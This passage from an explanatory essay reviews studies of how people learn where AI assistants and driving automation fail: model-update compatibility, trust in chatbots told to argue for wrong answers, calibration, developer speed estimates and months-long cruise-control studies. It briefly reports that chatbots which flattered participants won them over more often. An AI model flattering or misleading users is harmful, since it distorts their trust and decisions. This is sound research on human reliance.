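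Noise had the largest effect. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that the rule covered, and never on others, the share of players making the right choice still climbed towards 100%, but more slowly. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share stayed close to half.

The payoffs may partly explain that last result. With failures on both sides of the rule, accepting Marvin's verdict on a "safe" object earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the clean version. Players gave up very little by pressing the button for everything, and the occasional loss of 16 cents was a strong reason to press it. But the results also make learning look easier than it was. Each version had 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those people may have been trying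 and failing to learn.

Little other research has compared patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society conference paper that returns to the subject.

### From the assembly line to the office

Learning is easier in the game than in an office because every choice is scored immediately, the rule stays the same, and the player can see the few features that matter. If people cannot learn a noisy boundary under these conditions, an office manager is unlikely to learn one from a chatbot she checks occasionally.

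In other ways the manager is better off. A player who loses 16 cents learns only that Marvin was wrong, while a manager who finds a missed duplicate can see that the name is spelled "Jon Smith" on one claim and "John Smith" on the other. She may learn more from one such error than from a dozen scores. She can also run the same claims again with the spelling corrected, whereas a player can't choose which objects come next. And she knows something about expense claims. Bansal and colleagues removed that sort of knowledge from the game to study learning about the adviser by itself.

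Artificial tasks are therefore good for comparing patterns of errors, because everything else stays the same. They are a poor guide to how many encounters a real user needs, since the 45 rounds involve one player and one rule and don't translate into weeks of office work. But they do suggest that an accurate mental model doesn't always take long use. Many players learned a clean rule within a single game, and extra rounds helped little when the rule was noisy.

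### When the system changes

In a companion experiment, reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran the game for 150 rounds and replaced Marvin at round 75 with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some players, the new version failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong. If Marvin used to fail on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For other players, the new version was also right 85% of the time but failed on some objects that the old one had got right.

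The first kind of update raised players' scores, but the second lowered them below those of players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin throughout. Players lost 16 cents for each mistake while they learned where the updated Marvin failed. Their performance steadied again in time.

The design made this outcome likely. A player who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round with the old version and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents with the new one. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better version is worth at most 15 cents more, while a single wrong acceptance costs 16 cents. The same update might have increased earnings if the game had lasted a thousand rounds or the penalty for mistakes had been smaller. The experiment shows that users can lose out while they relearn when a system fails. Whether an update is still worthwhile depends on how much better the new version is and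 how long it stays in service.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is still right wherever the user trusted the old one and it was right. Developers cannot know what each user trusts, so they can use a stricter measure that covers everything the old version got right:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

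In the earlier example of an assistant that went from 90 to 95 correct jobs out of 100, the new version was also correct on 85 of the 90 jobs the old one got right. Its compatibility was 85/90, or 94%, but the manager still lost 100 cents by trusting it as before.

Ordinary training does nothing to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements were all more accurate, but their compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. (Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures are probably extreme.)

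Their remedy is to change what the training penalises. A classifier learns by reducing a loss *L*, which is large when it gives the correct answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

*L*_c = *L* + λ*D*

The term *D*, which they call dissonance, equals the ordinary loss on examples that the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ set to 1, a new error on an example the old version got right counts twice as much as an error on one it got wrong. A larger λ makes the new version more compatible but somewhat less accurate. In their tests, accuracy fell only a little with the first gains in compatibility and more with later ones. They also tried penalising any departure from the old version's predictions, but that encourages the new version to copy the old one's mistakes too.

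Today's chatbots also get worse at some things when they improve on average. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points, and the newer model did reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

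The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction score by 3.9 points. Almost all of that fall disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting, so a person reading the answers might not have noticed it, but it would affect a program that expects an exact format. They also chose tests on which the models had mixed results, which leaves plenty of room for change, so the share of everyday requests that get worse is probably smaller.

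Small updates may disturb users less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looks at models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It reports that new versions lost some of the abilities of old ones even when they scored better overall, but that minor updates within one generation could be more stable than major ones.

These studies measure models, and there is less evidence about how users respond to a new chatbot model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyzed the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with the old model, they had settled into fairly fixed ways of phrasing requests. With GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a typical new user's does. People seem to start exploring again when they get a new model, which should help them notice that old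 habits no longer fit. But variety in phrasing is only a sign of exploration, and the logs don't show whether these users learned where GPT-4 failed. They had also chosen the new model and knew they were using it, whereas a user whose provider replaces the model without notice has no such reason to start exploring.

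## Experiments on judging AI answers without knowing which are right

Players in the assembly-line game saw a score after every round, but people who ask an assistant a question usually see only the answer, and they often ask because they don't know it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can still learn how reliable an assistant is. They varied how often the assistant was right and whether people found out which answers were right.

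### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants began by answering 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rating their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half of them right, about what guessing would give.

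Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who chose the advisor's answer at the end of the fifth conversation.

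| Final conversation | Told the right answers? | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chatbot, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: chatbot, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: chatbot, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: chatbot, participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
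| Experiment 3: one-line hint, participant sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, participant sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: chatbot, participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human advisor, participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, and they relied less on advisors that had been wrong. But after an advisor had misled them four times in a row, 61% still followed it on a question where about 40% would have switched by chance. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

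Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the right answers. An advisor that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time, and reliance did not change steadily from one conversation to the next.

Both experiments ended on a question that the participant was unsure about, which makes persuasion easy. For Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues chose the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. They also decided at random who would learn the right answers. The result was much the same. People who learned them distinguished sharply between good and bad advisors (67% against 21%), and people who didn't learn them showed no such distinction. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.)

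The 67% is hardly a success, though, because these participants gave up a right answer that they were almost certain of. They did so because the advisor had been right four times, which is too few to rule out a 50% failure rate at 95% confidence. Feedback had taught them how good the advisor was in general, and they applied that to a case where it was wrong. Only 38% of those who had the same advisor but no feedback made this mistake.

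Half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a single line that named an answer as correct, without reasons. They followed it less often than the others followed the chatbot (17% against 42% overall), but the advisor's record made a similar difference in both groups. Conversation seems to make people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at telling good advisors from bad.

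Talking with a chatbot did help participants judge individual claims. In the first four rounds, when a chatbot disagreed with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its claim was true and 48% when it was false. One-line hints showed no such difference. Participants often resisted false arguments, but they didn't come to distrust the advisor that kept making them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

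Experiment 4 switched to adults recruited online and compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. Everyone who received advice also learned the right answers. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A perfect record helped the chatbot but made no clear difference for humans. The human advisors had no special knowledge and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to an expert.

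Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and "is lost rather than gained". In Experiment 4, the chatbot won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, and its success rate after four right answers was not significantly higher. That comparison is slightly unfair, because most of the first claims were true and half of the last ones were false. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised the chatbot's success rate from 74% to 90%.

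High initial trust may also be sensible. GPT-4.5 could answer these questions correctly when nobody told it to mislead, and people who had used similar chatbots had some reason to expect good answers. The experiment made that expectation false, and people without feedback had little chance to find out.

The experiments also differed from ordinary use in other ways. The conversations took place in a single session, the first three experiments used only students, and nobody earned anything for being right. An ordinary assistant may also back down when a user challenges a mistake, whereas these advisors were instructed to defend it. But an advisor that is always wrong should be much easier to detect than one that is wrong 5% of the time, so if people can't detect the first without feedback, they are unlikely to detect the second.

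### What people go by instead

When people don't know the right answer, they have to judge an AI's answer by what they can see, such as its length and tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants did not see those probabilities. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

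One of their measures is calibration error. The researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |conf*ₘ* − acc*ₘ*|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the share of right answers in that bin. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

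Readers did worse than the models on both. Discrimination was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own confidence, but only about 0.59 to 0.60 for readers. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably explains some of this. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers had no way to know this. It doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which depends only on whether readers were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

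In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and had the model say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with length. But longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording matched the model's own confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Readers can evidently use a model's expressions of doubt when those expressions match its own confidence.

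Time and effort don't seem to make up for a lack of knowledge. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with help from a language model or retrieved passages averaged more than 60% confidence in their wrong verdicts, and their accuracy had little to do with how long they took. Flattery may also affect people's judgments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots that flattered people in their opening message were more likely to win them over, but the flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have been the cause.

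Another cue is whether the advisor agrees with what the user already thinks. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment that varied advisors' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with participants. Participants who got no feedback reported more trust in advisors who agreed with them. Accuracy did not affect that trust, but it had some effect on how much the advice changed their confidence.

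Agreement can be a good cue for people who know the subject. Suppose a user answers two-option questions correctly with probability *q*, an assistant does so with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate assistant on 82% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, so she can tell the two apart by counting disagreements. A user who is right half the time will agree with either assistant on exactly 50% of questions, so counting disagreements won't help her tell them apart.

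The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were in the second position. They got about half the questions right, and the design ensured that every advisor agreed with them in two of the first four conversations. Experts asking about their own field might learn more without feedback than these students did. But the formula assumes that the user and the assistant make mistakes independently, and an assistant that shares a user's misconception will agree with her and be wrong. She may also examine its reasoning less closely when she agrees with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

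### The errors that people notice

Users of real assistants do catch some mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using open questions about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements from chatbots. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. More than half of those who had noticed any recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and a few relied on intuition or common sense.

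About half said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked, and 11% said they never did. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Ryser and colleagues see this kind of adjustment as calibrated trust, but they could not test whether people's trust matched the chatbots' accuracy because they had no record of how often the chatbots were right. Some participants contradicted themselves, claiming to check everything while accepting summaries uncritically. A few seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination.

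People who check only what looks wrong will miss plausible mistakes. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging study, suggests that fluent, coherent falsehoods may not trigger the mental processes people use to verify facts.

This gives users a distorted tally, and longer use doesn't correct it. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and a user notices three in ten of those errors. After 100 answers she has seen about three mistakes and estimates a failure rate of 3%. After 1,000 answers she has seen about 30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. She is now much surer of an estimate that is still less than a third of the true rate. The office manager avoided this problem by going through every file herself.

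### When everyday work reveals errors

It is fair to reply that everyday work often reveals errors without anyone setting out to check. A program fails to run, or a colleague points out that a total is wrong. Jones and colleagues compared perfect feedback with none at all, while most work lies somewhere in between. They note that real feedback can come late, depend on many causes or never arrive. Common tasks differ a great deal in this respect:

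| Task | When an error shows | How clearly it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Code or a spreadsheet formula that fails to run | Within seconds | Very clearly |
| A new version of the user's own letter | When she reads it | Clearly, since she knows what she meant |
| A fact or a reference | When someone looks it up | Clearly, but often nobody looks |
| Code that runs but mishandles an edge case | When the case comes up, perhaps months later | Clearly, if someone traces the fault |
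| A summary of a long document | When someone reads the original | Poorly, since an omission leaves no trace in the summary |
| Advice on diet, investments or a job application | After weeks or years | Poorly, since other things also affect the outcome |
| A question about history, politics or a quarrel | Often never | Often there is no decisive answer |

People should be able to learn quickly how reliable an assistant is at the tasks near the top, at least for errors they can see. For tasks near the bottom, someone may use an assistant for years without learning much about its reliability. If the provider updates the model every few months, the model that gave someone career advice may also have been replaced by the time they see how the advice turned out.

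Some tasks belong in several rows. When the assistant lists duplicate expense claims, the manager can see at a glance whether each pair is really a duplicate, but the duplicates it missed aren't on the list. If it lists 12 genuine pairs and misses three others, the result looks perfect to her. Similarly, a crash proves that code has a fault, but faulty code can also run without crashing.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

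Programmers see an assistant's errors sooner than most users, but they can still misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

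The researchers measured the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

These developers predicted how long a task would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without. They also noticed the AI's mistakes, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. But they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same task twice. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

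The trial was small, the developers reported their own times, and they knew their large, complex projects unusually well. It also tested tools from early 2025, which much more capable ones have replaced. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

The slowdown has probably disappeared. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the original study, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they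 didn't want to do without it. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff gave more accurate estimates because they knew about the gap between believed and measured gains. They may instead have overcorrected for the results of the first trial, or their work may benefit less from AI.

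## Studies that follow the same users for weeks or months

People who misjudge an assistant in an hour-long lab session might learn to judge it well after months of use. To find out, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly, and they have done this most carefully with drivers. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver sets and slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors miss some things, such as a motorcycle riding near the edge of the lane. Because engineers know these limits, researchers can mark a driver's beliefs about them right or wrong, which is much harder with a chatbot.

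### Learning that levels off early

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a test car along the same route ten times within two months. They learned fastest at the start, and both their learning and their trust in the system levelled off after the fifth drive. By then they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours.

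The drivers' progress followed the power law of learning, under which each further session of practice brings a smaller gain than the one before. If a learner gets *E*₁ things wrong in the first session, the number in session *n* is

*Eₙ* = *E*₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* sets the pace. Take a driver who starts with 40 wrong or missing beliefs, and let *b* be 0.5 (both figures are invented). She has 28 left on the second drive, 23 on the third, 20 on the fourth, 18 on the fifth and 13 on the tenth. She corrects 22 beliefs between the first drive and the fifth, but only five more between the fifth and the tenth. Each halving takes four times as many drives as the last: she gets down to 20 on drive 4, to 10 on drive 16 and to 5 on drive 64.

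People's mental models can stabilize while still being wrong. Beggiato and colleagues found that limits drivers had read about but never met on the road tended to disappear from their mental models, so in that respect the models got worse with experience. The route was the same every time, so drivers had little new to learn on the later drives. Heavy rain or an unfamiliar road might have led them to start learning again.

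Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports the same kind of forgetting in a simulator experiment with 51 drivers. One group read a correct description of ACC, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and a third read one that added problems which never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times in six weeks. The mental models of the other two groups moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group and in the group warned of problems that never occurred. It fell and did not recover in the group given the idealised description, whose drivers kept meeting failures they had not been told about.

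Forgetting helped the over-warned drivers, because the problems they forgot did not exist. Drivers on the road, however, forgot limits that the system really had. If a problem hasn't come up on a driver's own trips, she can't tell whether it doesn't exist or just hasn't happened yet.

The simulator experiment also measured drivers' behaviour by giving them a visual task to work on while driving. A driver who expected trouble would be likely to leave the task alone for a while. Correctly informed drivers did this when ACC was approaching a situation it might not handle. Drivers who had read the idealised description did not at first, but after experiencing the failure once, they slowed down on the task in similar situations on later drives. When a failure is obvious, one encounter can be enough to change what people do.

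### Six months with a new car

Ordinary car owners choose where they drive, and many never read the manual. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) within the previous six weeks. The drivers took the same test six times in six months. Eight questions covered what the system does and 15 covered its limits. Most were true-or-false, and drivers also rated their confidence in those answers. The table shows the average results for the 37 people who finished.

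| Week | Functions | Limits | Overall score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

Drivers knew what the system does almost from the start. Their knowledge of its limits improved, almost entirely in the first month, but this gain is uncertain. Changes as large as those in the overall score and the limits score would occur by chance 7% or 8% of the time if nobody had learned anything. People may also have learned from answering the same questions six times.

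The rise in confidence is much clearer. Confidence went up by 13.5 points, about twice as much as the overall score, and it kept rising after the score had stopped. (The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a driver with no confidence at all still scored 25%.)

These averages hide large differences between drivers, whom Carney and colleagues sorted into four groups by final score and confidence. Ten people finished with high scores and high confidence, having gained 15 points since the first test. Eight had high scores but less confidence, and they had gained 25 points. Seven finished with low scores and low confidence, having lost 11 points. The remaining 12, nearly a third of the owners, lost about 4 points while their confidence rose by 18.5.

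Sorting people by their final scores exaggerates such differences. People who guessed well on the last test were more likely to land in a high-scoring group and seem to have improved, and the reverse is true of those who guessed badly. The scores are therefore not enough to conclude that owning the car made seven people worse at understanding it. But first scores were a poor guide to who would learn, since the group that gained 25 points and the group that lost 11 both started at about 63%.

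At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator. In three situations the simulated cruise control did not respond to what was ahead: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a vehicle that had drifted to one side of its lane. Owners with higher test scores didn't react faster, which Carney and colleagues attributed to the small sample. They then added drivers from an earlier experiment, whom researchers had selected and trained to have either weak or strong mental models. In the combined group, drivers with higher scores reacted faster in all three situations. But the added groups differed in training as well as in score, so the combined result is weaker evidence that an owner's score predicts how quickly that owner will react.

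The test may also have measured the owners' knowledge imperfectly. It asked about a typical system, but their cars had different ones, so some answers marked wrong may have been right for the driver's own car.

### Time and the variety of failures

Six months of driving may teach people little about limits because it brings them few failures. Suppose that one kind of failure comes up on one drive in 500, and that an owner uses cruise control on ten drives a week. In six months she makes 260 drives. The chance that she meets this failure at least once is

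1 − 0.998²⁶⁰ = 0.41

If the system has ten such limits, she will run into about four of them on average. She can learn the rest only from the manual or from other people, and if she is like the drivers in Beggiato's study, she will probably forget them.

Driving simulators can expose people to rare events in a single afternoon. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) used one to separate the amount of experience from its variety. Sixteen people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control took part in four sessions, about a week apart, with five test situations in each. One group met only routine difficulties, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

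Both groups understood the system better after each session, but the group that encountered rare events was ahead from the first session. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary (2023), the routine group needed all four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. With so few participants, part of that early lead may be due to chance differences between the groups. Still, a fourfold difference in the time needed is hard to explain if learning depends only on time spent with the system.

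The people who met rare failures also trusted the system less and found driving with it more demanding. Their lower trust was not necessarily better calibrated, because the researchers exposed them to far more of these failures than an ordinary month of driving would bring. Someone in this group could learn exactly where cruise control fails and still greatly overestimate how often it does.

People seem to learn less when the same failure repeats. For *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students use adaptive cruise control in a simulator for five minutes a day over ten days. The system always worked for one group and failed on half the days for another. For the third group, it failed every day by suddenly accelerating once the car passed 50 miles an hour. The first group's trust rose from about the fifth day, while the third group rated their trust as "moderate" throughout.

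Kazi and colleagues consider that level of trust inappropriate, but their scale may partly explain it. It averaged ten ratings, including how predictable the system was and how confident the students were in their own ratings. Both of these could be high for a system that lurched forward at 50 miles an hour every time, because its behavior would be predictable and a student could be quite certain that it was bad. The students also drew diagrams of how the system worked, which settled quickly but differed from the designers' model.

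A reasonable hypothesis is that people's mental models improve over time if they see a variety of failures, and that otherwise people mainly become more confident. This would explain why Beggiato's drivers stopped learning on a route they knew, and why some owners learned so much more than others. In a 2020 study cited by Carney and colleagues, Novakazi and colleagues combined driving data from 132 people with interviews of 12 of them. They concluded that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped to improve it.

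But none of these studies tested the hypothesis over months of ordinary driving. Carney and colleagues asked owners every week whether the car had done anything they didn't understand, but could not explain why some owners improved and others didn't. A proper test would count the different failures each driver had met and check whether that number predicted knowledge of the system's limits better than miles driven or months of use did.

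### Months with an AI assistant

Researchers have also begun to follow users of AI systems over time, but they have mostly measured trust or skill. A user can gain both without learning where the system makes mistakes.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in six months. Each survey included four mathematics problems that participants could use ChatGPT to solve. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to either earlier conversations, the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or no personal information.

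Two smaller studies looked at devices in everyday life. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed an Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. *Wearing Trust* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on single interviews with 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used health trackers or similar devices for at least four months. Its evidence of change therefore comes from their memories.

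| Study | Trust | Skill | Accuracy of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hümmer and colleagues: three surveys in six months | Rated reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8 | Share of problems solved stayed at about three quarters | Confidence on the hardest problem rose, but success didn't |
| Akbulut and colleagues: five days | Rated competence rose in all three groups | Not measured | Not measured |
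| Senette: one user, nine months | Not measured | Repeated commands after a failure fell from about 20% to under 10% | One belief improved, then expectations outran the device |
| Meng and colleagues: one interview after four months or more | Came to depend on the situation | Not measured | Not measured |

In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.14 points a day, and they rose just as much for people whose chatbot remembered nothing. That chatbot could not learn about its users during the week, so any improvement had to come from the users, who may have learned to ask better questions or simply grown used to it. They did not rate its answers as any more appropriate at the end. Advice about a friendship seldom proves right or wrong within a week, so they had little chance to discover mistakes. Their first ratings may have been too low, in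 which case the rise made their trust more accurate, but this can't be determined without a measure of how good the advice was.

Hümmer and colleagues could check people's beliefs about their solutions against the right answers. The hardest problem asked for the most profitable plan within a set of constraints. The share of people who thought their solution was correct rose from 64% to 81% and then 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near half (50%, 47% and 48%). Over the same period, the share who consulted ChatGPT about this problem rose from 41% to 64%.

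These percentages are less certain than they look. Some people left between surveys and others joined, taking the number of participants from 21 to 36 to 23, so the rise in confidence may partly reflect who took part. Some participants also skipped questions. In the last survey, 15 of the 16 who answered thought they were right, while 11 of 23 submitted solutions were correct. Even if all 11 came from those 16 people, at least four believed in a wrong answer. Some people were therefore still overconfident in the last survey, when 96% of participants used AI daily (up from 52% in the first), but these results don't show that using AI caused their overconfidence.

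Among the same people, the share who said they could check difficult work fell from 86% to 68%, while the share who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52% to 74%. They seem to have noticed that they were weak at checking and used AI more anyway. Their higher rating of its reliability may have been partly correct, if ChatGPT improved during those months.

Senette's study separates skill from belief most clearly, although it concerns one person. The woman found that Alexa still responded when she called it "Alessa", and she had to repeat herself less and less, though Amazon may also have improved the speech recognition. Her idea of the device also changed. At first she expected it to have a fixed set of songs, like the music player she was used to. Later she understood that she could ask for almost any music or information.

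This success led her to ask for more than Alexa could do. She began to treat it as a conversation partner, and after hearing the evening's television listings she would ask why a certain programme was missing. Alexa usually handled each request separately, so it couldn't connect her question to the listings it had just given. These failures became more apparent as she grew confident. Months of practice had made her better at familiar requests, but had also led her to try new ones, where her beliefs about what Alexa could do were wrong.

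Many of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed first trusted their devices because of a high price or a well-known brand, and later because of screens full of graphs. With longer use, they compared the readings with how their bodies felt. One person believed a report of bad sleep only after waking up tired. Another found the device accurate during a run but strange while sitting down. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has high temporal specificity because it changes with the situation.

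Meng and colleagues warn that checking a tracker's readings against how one feels can confirm an error as easily as correct it. High blood pressure, for example, often causes no symptoms, so a wearer who dismisses every reading that doesn't match how she feels will dismiss some of the most important ones. The study did not test how accurate the devices were.

### From cruise control to a changing assistant

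After six months, owners of cars with adaptive cruise control answered only about two thirds of questions about its limits correctly. Adaptive cruise control should be easier to learn than an AI assistant, because it does one job, its limits depend largely on what its sensors can detect, and the manual describes them. When it misses a motorcycle, an attentive driver notices within seconds. An assistant has no comparable list of limits, and many of its errors are never discovered, so ordinary use probably teaches people even less about where it fails.

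Unlike drivers, users of assistants can safely try to make the system fail. The office manager can also send her assistant more kinds of requests in a week than a driver meets kinds of failure in a year. If learning depends on variety, she could learn faster than a car owner, provided she checks the answers.

Model updates make it harder to learn about rare failures than about everyday use. DeepSeek replaced the model behind one of its names about every two months. That is enough time to learn what people can pick up in three and a half hours, such as how to phrase a request or which common tasks go wrong. But a user has only a 41% chance of encountering some rare failures in half a year. She may never learn about these from her own use, however long she uses the assistant, because the model changes before she encounters them.

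Forgetting a system's limits also matters less when the system changes. A driver who forgets that cruise control can miss motorcycles is in danger for as long as she owns the car, whereas a user who forgets that her assistant once failed at long documents may be better off if an update has since fixed the problem. But she is no better able than the driver to tell which warnings are out of date. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, but with an assistant, somebody would first have to check that the limits still exist.

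People also change what they use an assistant for. In surveys by Hümmer and colleagues, the share of people using AI for routine work rose from 19% to 65%, and the share using it for research rose from 52% to 83%. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have started giving it contracts or medical questions only last week. She is still on the steep early part of the learning curve for those tasks, but she has the confidence she gained from a year of easier ones.

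## What usage records show about new and experienced users

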